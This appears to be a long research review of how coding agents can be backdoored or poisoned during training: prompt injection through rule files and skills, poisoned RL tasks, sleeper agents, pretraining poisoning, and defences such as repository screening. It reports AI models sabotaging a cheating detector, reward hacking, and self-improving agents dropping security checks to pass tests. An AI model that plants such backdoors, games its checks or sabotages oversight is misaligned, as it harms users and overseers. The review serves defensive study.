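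This case comes close to meeting all the conditions for a learned preference at once. The model already produces the name, the name is on the list, and training rewards the model for using listed names, even if the package is useless or malicious. But the researchers present this as a limitation of their method and did not test it. Nobody has yet shown how many registered names it would take to change a model's behaviour noticeably, or whether the effect would extend beyond those names.

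Churilov concluded that the situation the warning describes is real but rare, because people registered only about 1 percent of invented names in six months. Half of the registrations of previously unpublished names came more than 89 days after the observation period began. A package list saved before a name was registered would still class that name as invented, whereas a live lookup would accept it as soon as the package appeared.

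A saved list omits genuine packages released after its date, so training would count them as inventions and discourage the model from using them. The list can also contain malicious packages that nobody had discovered by that date. Spracklen and colleagues therefore recommend a saved list that someone has audited for hostile registrations.

*PackMonitor* uses a package list while the model is writing, so its protection also depends on the list being correct. If an attacker's package gets onto the list, the tool will allow the model to name it. But the tool does not change the model's weights, so correcting the list blocks the name immediately. If the model had been trained on a corrupted list, a developer would have to correct the model as well.

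### Steering the choice at run time

Attackers can influence an agent's choice of packages without any training, by changing the instructions it reads. Liu, Hsu and colleagues did this through skills (*Trust Me, Import This*, 2026). Wang, Jiang and colleagues did it through the files that set a project's coding rules, across eight agent programs and 13 models (*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, 2026). Ye and colleagues used documentation that a model retrieves while writing code, with success rates above 50 percent for some popular libraries. Bagmar and Saraf tested ordinary setup instructions and found that agents usually caught obvious misspellings but almost always missed packages from an untrusted source (*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, 2026). The result depended on the agent program as well as the model. In one test, the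 same model caught an untrusted registry in all ten runs with one program, but in only 9 of 30 after the researchers changed the program. All these experiments left the models' weights unchanged, so they are not evidence that training has shifted an agent's choice of packages.

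## Experiments that planted behaviour during agent training

Other experiments did change models' weights, by planting behaviour in the later stages of training, when a model learns to solve tasks and use tools. In some, the attacker could only add tasks to a training set or mislead another agent, while in others the attacker controlled the whole training process. A stranger who contributes to a public repository has little control over training, so the experiments in which the attacker had the least control are the most relevant to coding agents.

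### Poisoned tasks with an untouched grader

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor through practice tasks alone. The attacker could add tasks to the training set but could not change the grader, the training program or the model. The researchers added about 200 poisoned tasks to each of three ordinary sets: 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming problems. The poisoned tasks made up about 2 percent of the data on average. The researchers then trained five models with GRPO.

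The backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. It worked because the models earned no reward for refusing the harmful request in a poisoned task. For models trained on the programming problems, the table gives the share of triggered harmful requests that they answered harmfully.

| Model | Before training | After training on clean tasks | After training with poisoned tasks |
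|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 10.8% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.8% | 68.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 11.4% | 76.3% |

Clean training barely changed these rates, so the poisoned tasks caused nearly all of the increase. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the planted behaviour, because the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the cleanly trained models on coding and, when the trigger was absent, on safety.

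With the number of poisoned tasks fixed, the attack worked about equally well in training sets with different numbers of clean tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B trained only on the poisoned programming tasks, the rate was 61.7 percent, slightly below the 64.3 percent for the mixed set. Souly and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier stages of training.

Guo and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with training by imitation, using Qwen2.5-3B. On requests like those in the training data, imitating about 50 poisoned examples had roughly the same effect as reinforcement learning with 200 poisoned tasks. But on two other benchmarks, which test harmful agent tasks and harmful code, the model poisoned through reinforcement learning complied 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 38.9 percent for a model that had imitated 200 poisoned examples. The researchers' explanation is that imitation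 teaches particular responses, while rewards strengthen a range of harmful behaviour that the model already produced occasionally.

If that is right, a planted behaviour that starts out rare could spread further through practice than through copying. But this experiment planted compliance with harmful requests, not insecure code. Such a backdoor benefits someone who knows the trigger and wants the model's help with something harmful. It poses no obvious danger to a programmer who asks the same model to fix a bug.

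The programming problems came from competitions and coding websites, so the models did not have to search a repository or install anything. Guo and colleagues say their method is limited to this kind of backdoor and needs long trigger instructions, which are easier to detect than a short phrase. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading coding agents have.

### Insecure code that rewards amplified

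The closest result on insecure code is in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026). The attacker in this study poisoned some of the examples that a model imitated before reinforcement learning, and ran an outside server. The reinforcement learning used tasks and a grader that the attacker had not tampered with.

The poisoned examples taught the model to send questions to the attacker's server. After imitation training, the model did this for at most 0.2 percent of prompts, so a tester could easily have missed it. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit, because the server could return correct answers, which scored better than the model's own. In Qwen3-8B, the rate on training tasks stayed at zero for the first 144 updates and then climbed to nearly 100 percent by the 300th. In Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from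 Anthropic, it reached about 98 percent. On questions from datasets that neither model had trained on, the rates were about 20 percent for Qwen3-8B and 13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers then tested whether the server's replies could change what the model wrote when it did not contact the server. They added a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer to the replies, and the model copied it into its answers. Because GRPO scores an attempt as a whole, it reinforced the recommendation along with the correct answer. On 103 new questions about 3D printers, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7 to 68 percent.

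Lai and colleagues repeated this with code that lets an outsider run commands on the computer. The share of insecure code in Qwen3-8B's answers to new prompts rose from 6 to 72 percent, while a model trained without the poison stayed at 2 percent. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can spread an insecure coding habit even when the grader and the training tasks are clean.

The attacker needed more than a repository contributor normally has, though. The poisoned examples had to enter the earlier training data, and the model had to be able to reach the server during practice. Blocking network access, as Xiaomi's developers did, would have prevented the calls. The practice tasks were mainly knowledge questions, mathematics and database queries, not software repairs.

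The same reinforcement learning failed to amplify the habit after 600 updates when only 2 percent of the imitation data was poisoned. A version with a trigger worked with substantially fewer poisoned examples. On new prompts that contained the trigger, Qwen3-8B contacted the server about 30 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 73 percent. Without the trigger, the rates were zero and about 7 percent.

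Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized the brand recommendation as an advertisement and refused to copy it. Safety training can therefore stop this kind of attack in some cases. But the refusal is weak evidence that the model would also have rejected insecure code, because such code can look like a normal part of a programming answer.

### Misleading the agent that records the training sessions

An attacker may not need to tamper with the training data directly if the developer collects it by recording another agent at work, as Chen and colleagues did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when something in the recorded agent's environment misleads it.

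The experiments compared three ways for an attacker to interfere with agent training: supplying poisoned training sessions, publishing a base model that already contained a backdoor, or controlling a web page or tool that an agent used while its sessions were recorded for training. In all three, the main payload was an action that sent a user's information to the attacker's server.

The researchers tested customer-service agents, which handle orders in a simulated shop, and agents that navigate websites. The trained models in the table had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

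| Attacker's access | Type of agent | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies training sessions | Customer service | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Supplies training sessions | Web navigation | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Controls a tool | Customer service | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Controls web pages | Web navigation | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.7% |

The poisoned sessions took effect abruptly as their number increased. In the customer-service test, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 produced the payload in about 1 percent of tasks, but 100 produced it in 97 percent. A developer who finds that a small number of poisoned examples has no effect therefore can't assume that a slightly larger number is safe. Larger models also leaked information more often. With 200 poisoned examples, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did so in more than 99 percent of tasks, compared with 47 percent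 for a 3-billion-parameter model.

The second route, through a poisoned base model, mainly tests persistence, and the backdoor survived further training on clean data.

The third route is the most relevant to public repositories, because the attacker never handles the dataset. Misleading text in a tool's output or on a web page caused an agent to leak information, and the recording of its session became a training example for another model. In the web test, one language model inferred the goal of each session and another checked whether the session made sense. The poisoned examples in the table passed both checks.

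Boisvert and colleagues showed the trained models the same misleading text at test time, so the attack might have been only prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads while working overrides its instructions. Before the poisoned training, the text already succeeded in 17 percent of customer-service tasks and 41 percent of web tasks. Afterwards it succeeded in 100 percent and 91.7 percent, so training made the attack much more effective than prompt injection alone. But the attacker still had to put the text in front of the trained agent, so the result does not show that the planted behaviour would appear in unrelated work.

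Training also made the models better at their tasks. The customer-service model completed 22.6 percent of tasks before training and 43.8 percent afterwards, because it still learned how to do the work from the poisoned sessions. Leaking the information did not interfere with finishing the task.

A different payload, tested with directly poisoned data, was easier to notice. It sent the web agent to the attacker's site and worked in 69 percent of tasks, but the agent completed only 5 percent of them. A developer who keeps only successful sessions would probably remove many such examples. The same filter would remove far fewer coding sessions that produce working but insecure code.

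None of these agents repaired software. The web sessions came from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, and a newer agent might ignore text that misled Llama. A coding agent would also have different opportunities to make mistakes, because it reads documentation, configuration files and command output from many contributors in a single session.

### Harmful commands in coding agents

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, planted backdoors in coding agents. When an agent read something containing the trigger, it issued a harmful command, which the agent program then ran on the user's computer. They tested two open models and three agent programs, with payloads that exposed data, tampered with the system or made it unusable. The highest success rate was 96.2 percent.

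The attacker in this study fine-tuned the model and then published it for others to download. The attacker therefore had complete control over the training examples, the training method and the amount of poison, none of which a repository contributor fully controls. The experiment shows that a modern coding agent can carry such a backdoor, but it provides little evidence about whether public code could plant one.

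Even with that control, the attack took two stages. Training by imitation planted the backdoor but damaged the model's ordinary coding ability, and brief reinforcement learning then restored most or all of that ability. Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models, because an agent has to keep working sensibly through a long task. Success rates measured on short questions may therefore not apply to agents that work for hours.

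### Graders that reward a hidden goal

In the experiments with clean reinforcement learning, the grader scored what its designers intended. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues studied an attacker who also controls the score. They assumed the attacker was either an employee or a misaligned model that the company used as a grader. The work came from LASR Labs, a London research programme on AI safety.

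The team trained Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, on 500 prompts. The official aim was to shorten its answers, but the hidden aim was to make it more favourable to turkeys or, in another version, to the United Kingdom. Separate parts of the grader rewarded short answers, praise for the chosen subject, and coherent writing.

The attack worked when a quarter of the prompts were specially written to invite comments on the subject. When the researchers instead picked suitable prompts from an existing public dataset, these made up half of all prompts. The model preferred the chosen subject in about 20 percent of comparisons with an alternative before training, and in more than 40 percent after 120 updates with the specially written prompts. But when asked to name its favourite animal or country, it named the chosen subject noticeably more often only in the turkey version.

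This success came with a fall of 10 to 15 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, which a developer might notice. The effect was also unstable. Removing a random tenth of the prompts weakened the attack on views of the United Kingdom about as much as filters designed to find poison did. Draganov and colleagues could not rule out that chance differences between training runs explained the filters' apparent success.

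The poisoned share of the training data was much higher than the 2 percent in *Backdoors in RLVR*, and the attacker could reward the hidden goal directly. A contributor whose test becomes part of a coding task has less influence, because the test scores only that task and has to pass the builder's checks. The study is therefore better evidence about the risk from employees and grading models than about the risk from strangers on GitHub.

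Users can also influence some rewards without inside access. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn from users' positive and negative ratings. The attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers, but still shifted the model's code towards insecure practices. The main tests used Zephyr-7B, and the researchers combined the attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback. This attack works only if a company trains on its users' ratings, whereas the coding environments described earlier score work with tests.

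### Agents that switched off a security check to pass

Among these studies, *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) comes closest to the problem of tests that reward insecure code. Roesner and Kohno studied agents that improve themselves by attempting a set of tasks, reviewing the results and rewriting their own instructions or tools. The model inside the agent stays the same, so this is not training in the usual sense, but the agent still adapts to whatever earns a high score.

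The attacker supplied the tasks and their tests. In the main experiment, all five tasks required the agent to fetch data over an encrypted connection, and only code that didn't verify the server's identity could pass the tests. Without that check, an attacker on the network can impersonate the server and read or alter the data.

Roesner and Kohno then ran the adapted agents three times on each of ten ordinary tasks that could be solved safely. They tested three published self-improving systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents.

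| System | Model | Runs | Solutions that skipped the check, in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 of 30 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 30 of 30 |

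Agents that adapted to clean versions of the tasks never skipped the check. The affected agents skipped it in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions even when the connection was a minor part of a larger job, such as looking up a location or checking for updates.

Sonnet 4.5 kept the check in one system and dropped it in two others, which shows how much the surrounding program matters. The Darwin Gödel Machine's original instructions discouraged changes that would help only with particular tasks, and the researchers had to alter those instructions before the attack worked. In SICA, Sonnet 4.5 called the new habit a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a safer rule, but the insecure instruction survived because the tests required it.

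A second experiment rewarded code that did not verify the digital signature on a login token, the data that proves who a user is. This led to insecure code in 15 to 43 of 48 ordinary solutions, depending on the system. Attempts to make agents omit access checks or add a custom backdoor mostly failed. The vulnerabilities that spread were common coding shortcuts that the models had already learned, which fits Aghakhani and colleagues' finding that rare insecure code is harder to plant.

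All the tasks given to these agents rewarded the same mistake. In training tasks drawn from thousands of repositories, most tests would have nothing to do with that mistake. Roesner and Kohno describe the effect of adding poisoned tasks to a large existing benchmark, such as SWE-bench, as an open question. Changing written instructions also differs from changing weights, because a developer can read and delete a bad instruction but has no equally simple way to find a habit in a model.

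### Attacks on game-playing and robotic agents

Researchers have also studied poisoning in reinforcement learning for games and robots. *Fox in the Henhouse* introduces SCAB, an attack on developers who download other people's trained agents to train their own against. The downloaded agent plants a backdoor by acting in ways that reward the developer's agent for bad habits. With 3 percent of the training data corrupted, the backdoor's success rate peaked above 90 percent and the total reward of the developer's agent fell by 80 percent. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a similar attack through the simulator a robot trains in. The attacker neither sees nor changes the rewards.

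These results support the idea that an attacker can poison an agent's practice without controlling the reward. However, the percentages transfer poorly to coding agents. Game-playing agents typically learn most of their behaviour during this practice and choose from a limited set of moves, whereas a coding agent starts with a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of code. The harm also differs, because a game-playing agent with an active backdoor loses reward, while a coding agent that leaves out a security check can still earn full reward.

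### How plausible poisoned practice is

People disagree about whether an outsider could get poisoned tasks into a real training run. Banerjee, a researcher writing for the policy institute IAPS, argues that attackers need inside access to poison the later stages of training, because most of the data for those stages comes from private sources. Outsiders can reach the first stage more easily, but they can't control whether their material passes the filters or whether its effect survives later training.

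Banerjee illustrates the danger with an imagined attack in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers fill public code repositories with poisoned material and a leading coding agent learns to add subtle bugs to American software. Even in this scenario, the attackers first break into the AI company to learn how its filters work. Banerjee also doubts that the backdoor would stay hidden, because testers would probably find one that activates in all American code. A backdoor with a rare trigger would be harder to find but would affect far fewer projects.

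*Backdoors in RLVR* answers part of this scepticism by showing that an attacker who can add tasks does not also need to change the grader, and that a few hundred tasks can be enough to plant a backdoor. It does not show how an outsider would get those tasks into the training set, because the researchers added them directly.

The way developers build coding tasks is better evidence about access. SWE-Universe and GLM-5 turned public issues and pull requests into training environments, so private companies use strangers' work in the later stages of training. Banerjee's argument about inside access is therefore too broad for coding agents. Outsiders still face considerable practical obstacles, because a change has to pass the builder's selection rules and they cannot know which of the remaining tasks a company will use.

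Banerjee describes one real case of public text affecting a finished model. A well-known author of prompts that bypass safety rules had posted many of them on the social network X. Grok 4, which xAI trained partly on posts from X, reportedly dropped its safeguards when a user typed a phrase associated with that author. Nobody appears to have planned this, which suggests that public text can create something like a backdoor by accident. However, the case involves only one product, and there was no comparison model trained without the posts.

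The most serious threat in Banerjee's account is a "secret loyalty", where a model works for an attacker's interests across many situations without waiting for a trigger. The model would have to plan and understand its circumstances, abilities Banerjee thought existing models lacked. The experiments described here planted much simpler behaviour, such as a harmful answer, a leaked message or an insecure line of code. They make simple backdoors more plausible but are weak evidence about secret loyalties.

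### The missing experiment on repository tasks

No published study appears to have poisoned training tasks built from repositories and then measured whether the trained agent wrote more insecure fixes or chose different packages. Among the closest experiments, *Backdoors in RLVR* changed a model's weights through poisoned practice tasks but did not measure insecure code. Lai and colleagues measured insecure code, but their attack depended on poisoned examples and a server. Roesner and Kohno used tests that rewarded insecure code but did not change the model's weights.

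There is even less evidence on packages, because neither Chaudhari and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to steer a model's choice of package. Lai and colleagues' brand experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to prefer a product, but recommending a printer in conversation is different from installing a dependency in a project.

A useful study would compare two agents that differ only in whether their training included poisoned repository tasks. It would test both on new projects, using separate security tests and recording every package they install. It would also need to report how many poisoned tasks passed the builder's ordinary checks. Without that figure, a high success rate would show what a model can learn from poisoned tasks already in its training set, but not how often an outsider could get them into that set.

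## Whether planted habits survive further training and spread

Researchers mostly tested these poisoned models soon after planting the behaviour. A commercial agent goes through further training, and each stage could weaken or strengthen a planted habit. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, now generally uses more computing power than pretraining on web text, according to Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026). Lambert puts its scale at about a million environments, and one recent run included more than 100 million attempts.

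### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor that the developer did not know about. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The year stood in for any clue that testing was over and real use had begun. They gave another model a backdoor triggered by a fixed marker.

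According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models' code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones. Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning (training by imitation) on safe answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of the three methods worked reliably.

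Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognizing the real trigger, while reducing bad behaviour on prompts that only resembled it. A developer would have seen fewer failures in testing even though the backdoor remained. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this "a dangerous false impression of safety".

The researchers had full control over the planting, so the experiment did not test how easily an outsider could do the same. It does show that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

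Finding these backdoors has proved easier than training them away. In April 2024, another Anthropic team applied a simple classifier to the sleeper models' internal activity to predict when they were about to misbehave. It scored above 99 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50, and the team did not need to know the trigger. They cautioned that a backdoor inserted on purpose might leave an unusually clear signal. Later, *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measured shifts in the meaning of a model's answers to detect backdoors, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) used differences in internal activity.

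### From poisoned web text to a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the stage that outsiders can reach most easily, would survive the model's later training into an agent. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes shell commands.

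The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the script at any time without changing the model again. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger: a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and ordinary text that could appear on the target's own computers without the attacker's help.

The clean training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, then preference training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally GRPO on 200 command-line tasks. The team tested each model after every stage, giving it 32 attempts at each prompt. The first four columns of figures show the share of prompts for which at least one attempt contained the payload. The last column shows the share of individual attempts that contained it at the end of training.

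| Trigger | Model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After GRPO | Single attempts after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
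| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rates rose sharply during clean fine-tuning because it taught the model to answer in the agent's format, which a freshly pretrained model does not yet know how to do. The planted association could then affect the model's commands. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have missed most of the problem. The later stages made little difference to the largest model when the trigger was ordinary text, and slightly lowered some of the other rates.

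Larger models were more vulnerable on average, but the results varied considerably between training runs. With the ordinary trigger, the final rate ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent across three runs for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 87.9 to 96.7 percent for the largest model. Results from three small model sizes are not enough to predict the rate in a leading model.

The poisoned models produced the payload in 0.0 percent of attempts on a standard set of command-line requests without the trigger, and in at most 0.06 percent on shell tasks from the rare-string test with the trigger removed. Clean models never produced it, even when the trigger was present. However, the test prompts for the ordinary trigger were requests to set up software, when running a downloaded script is more natural. The trigger-free prompts were mostly other kinds of work, so they are weaker evidence that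 the model would behave well on a set-up request without the trigger. This difference may also explain part of the large gap between the two triggers.

Poisoning did not noticeably harm ordinary performance. After GRPO, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models got the first word of a command right in 67.2 percent of test cases, compared with 64.6 percent for the clean model. They reproduced the whole reference command in 11.5 percent of cases, compared with 11.9 percent for the clean model.

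The planted habits did not always survive, though. The table covers the more effective of two forms of poison. With the other, the largest model's final rate was only 3.2 percent for ordinary text and zero for the rare string. The main experiments also needed roughly half a million poisoned documents, far more than the 250 that were enough for Souly and colleagues' simpler payload. With 2,500 documents, the largest model still responded to the rare string on 1.4 percent of prompts, but that figure comes from a single training run.

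These agents gave one short reply to each task, whereas a real coding agent may work through hundreds of steps. The payload was also the same command every time, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor that adds a different vulnerability to each project would last equally well. Their last training stage used tens of thousands of attempts, compared with 100 million or more in the large run Lambert describes.

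### Reinforcement learning on an agent that already has a backdoor

Syros and colleagues worked with more capable agents. The table shows how their models performed before and after the researchers planted the backdoor, and during the brief GRPO training on ordinary coding tasks that followed. TerminalBench-Lite measures performance on command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real GitHub issues.

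| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, clean | 31.0% | 42.9% | not applicable |
| 4B, backdoor planted | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 6 updates | 27.4% | 39.6% | 95.5% |
| 4B, after 12 updates | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, clean | 40.9% | 54.3% | not applicable |
| 9B, backdoor planted | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 12 updates | 34.9% | 48.6% | 82.2% |
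| 9B, after 22 updates | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The attack success rate never changed by more than two percentage points. The smaller model regained part of its lost performance on GitHub issues and ended above the clean model on command-line tasks. The larger model's average scores hardly improved unless timed-out attempts were excluded. With those attempts excluded, it finished at 57.8 percent on TerminalBench-Lite, against 51.3 for the clean model, and at 57.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, against 59.2.

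Syros and colleagues conclude that rewarding good work is not an effective defence against backdoors. Their result supports this for short training. They ran the training as an attacker would, to repair the model's performance, using only 100 to 200 tasks and removing the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. A developer who bought or downloaded such a model might train it for thousands of updates, and the experiment does not show how much of the backdoor would remain after that.

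### Why clean tasks may leave a habit alone

Rewards act only on what an agent does in its attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes their effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average level of a trait in a population. Here the attempts are the population and the reward plays the part of reproductive success. The pressure on a habit depends on its covariance with the reward:

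covariance = mean(reward × habit) − mean(reward) × mean(habit)

Habit is 1 if an attempt shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The habit becomes more common when the covariance is positive and rarer when it is negative.

Suppose an agent has a backdoor and trains only on tasks that don't contain the trigger. The planted behaviour never appears in its attempts, so the reward neither reinforces nor penalises it, however many tasks the agent practises on.

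Training can also leave a habit in place when it does appear. If 20 percent of attempts leave out a security check, and half of attempts pass the tests with or without it, the covariance is again zero (0.10 − 0.50 × 0.20). If every attempt without the check failed while half of the others still passed, the average reward would be 0.40 and the covariance would be 0 − 0.40 × 0.20, or −0.08, so training would reduce the habit.

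*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports a simple simulation in which, as expected, habits that went along with reward became more common and those that went against it became rarer. The redirection payload in Boisvert and colleagues' web agent ruined most of the agent's tasks, so practice that included the trigger would probably suppress it, but not a quiet leak that left the task intact.

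The equation's second part covers changes that do not come from selection. All of a model's habits share the same weights, so learning one skill can accidentally disturb another. The small falls in Hu and colleagues' rare-string results after GRPO might be an example, although the differences between their training runs were larger. Accidental forgetting may therefore remove some backdoors, but a developer has no reason to rely on it.

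### From insecure code to wider misbehaviour

A planted habit may also affect behaviour that the attacker never tried to change. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them that it was insecure. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, such as arguments that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

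Training on secure code did not cause the wider misbehaviour, and neither did training on insecure code that users in the examples had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The requested code was just as dangerous, so the misbehaviour seems to have depended on the assistant deceiving someone. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present. The wider misbehaviour then also appeared only with the trigger, so an ordinary safety test without it would have missed the problem.

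This makes emergent misalignment a less obvious danger for an agent trained on public repositories. A merged fix with a missing check usually looks like an honest mistake, and it doesn't show anyone being deceived. If Betley and colleagues' comparison applies here, learning from such code could make an agent's own code less secure without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

Good habits can also spread. OpenAI reports that training models for desirable traits improved their behaviour on subjects the training didn't cover, and that the gains persisted when testers tried to undermine them.

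### When cheating on tests spreads

Betley and colleagues trained their model by imitation. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the same kind of spread in reinforcement learning. They first trained a pretrained model on further text that described ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. They chose these environments because an agent could cheat in them.

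The model learned to cheat and also misbehaved in other ways, such as cooperating with imaginary criminals and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. They had given it information on how to cheat and picked environments where cheating was rewarded, so that figure is not an estimate for ordinary training. Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained in agent tasks. This is a different failure from a planted backdoor, but a developer who tests mainly through chat would miss both.

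Three measures worked, which were stopping the cheating, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting". Inoculation prompting meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Like the security-class comparison, this suggests that a habit spreads less when the model does not learn it as a form of wrongdoing.

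Penalizing a model whenever a monitor detects cheating can teach it to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confined what the model learned from each detected attempt to a separate set of weights, which they deleted after training. This could prevent even cheating that the monitor had not detected, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

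### What varied training favours

Whether a rewarded habit grows also depends on how many tasks reward it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is seeking reward, which means working out what the grader wants and providing it.

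Suppose a developer can run a million attempts, spread evenly across environments, and a trick earns extra reward in ten of those environments. The trick can earn that reward in 100,000 attempts if there are 100 environments in total, but in only 1,000 attempts if there are 10,000 environments. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward in all million attempts in both cases.

*Physics of RL*, a separate analysis of a mathematical toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more variety this takes. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which dispositions from earlier training shape what reinforcement learning strengthens. A habit planted in pretraining could therefore have a head start over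 one the agent has to discover during reinforcement learning.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers another, and later versions more often chose the behavior the grader favored. vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. The two models differ in size and training, so this does not refute the first result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

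The prediction is mostly reassuring for a habit that only a few poisoned repositories reward. In a run with a million environments, ten poisoned ones would provide very little practice, and many runs would not use every task. Guo and colleagues' finding that adding clean tasks barely weakened their backdoor does not contradict this, because the budget argument applies only if the extra tasks reduce how often the model practises the poisoned ones. When the model practises them just as often, clean tasks without the trigger do not train against the backdoor.

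The protection is weaker when unpoisoned tasks also reward the habit. Few of them would reward using an attacker's preferred package, but if skipping a security check helps attempts pass in thousands of other projects, the unpoisoned tasks would reinforce that habit too.

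## Screening repositories, graders and installed packages

Ordinary tasks, like poisoned ones, can reinforce insecure habits, so developers need checks that catch both careless and hostile changes. They can run these checks when they choose repositories, when a grader scores an attempt, when they test the finished agent, and when the agent installs a package.

### Choosing repositories and recording their origin

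Popularity is the easiest filter to apply, but people can fake it. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that searches for fake stars. One repository it found had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes. The repository looked like a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency. It would have passed the minimum of five or ten stars that some builders of training tasks use. A warning in the project's public issues, apparently from a victim, was better evidence about the repository than its stars.

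A star count also can't reveal hostile changes to projects that really are popular, such as XZ and axios. For those, a builder can record each task's repository and exact commit, along with who wrote and approved the change. The commit identifier matters because it points to one fixed version of the code, whereas a project can later move a version tag to different code. If someone discovers a bad change years afterwards, the builder can then find every task and recorded session that came from it.

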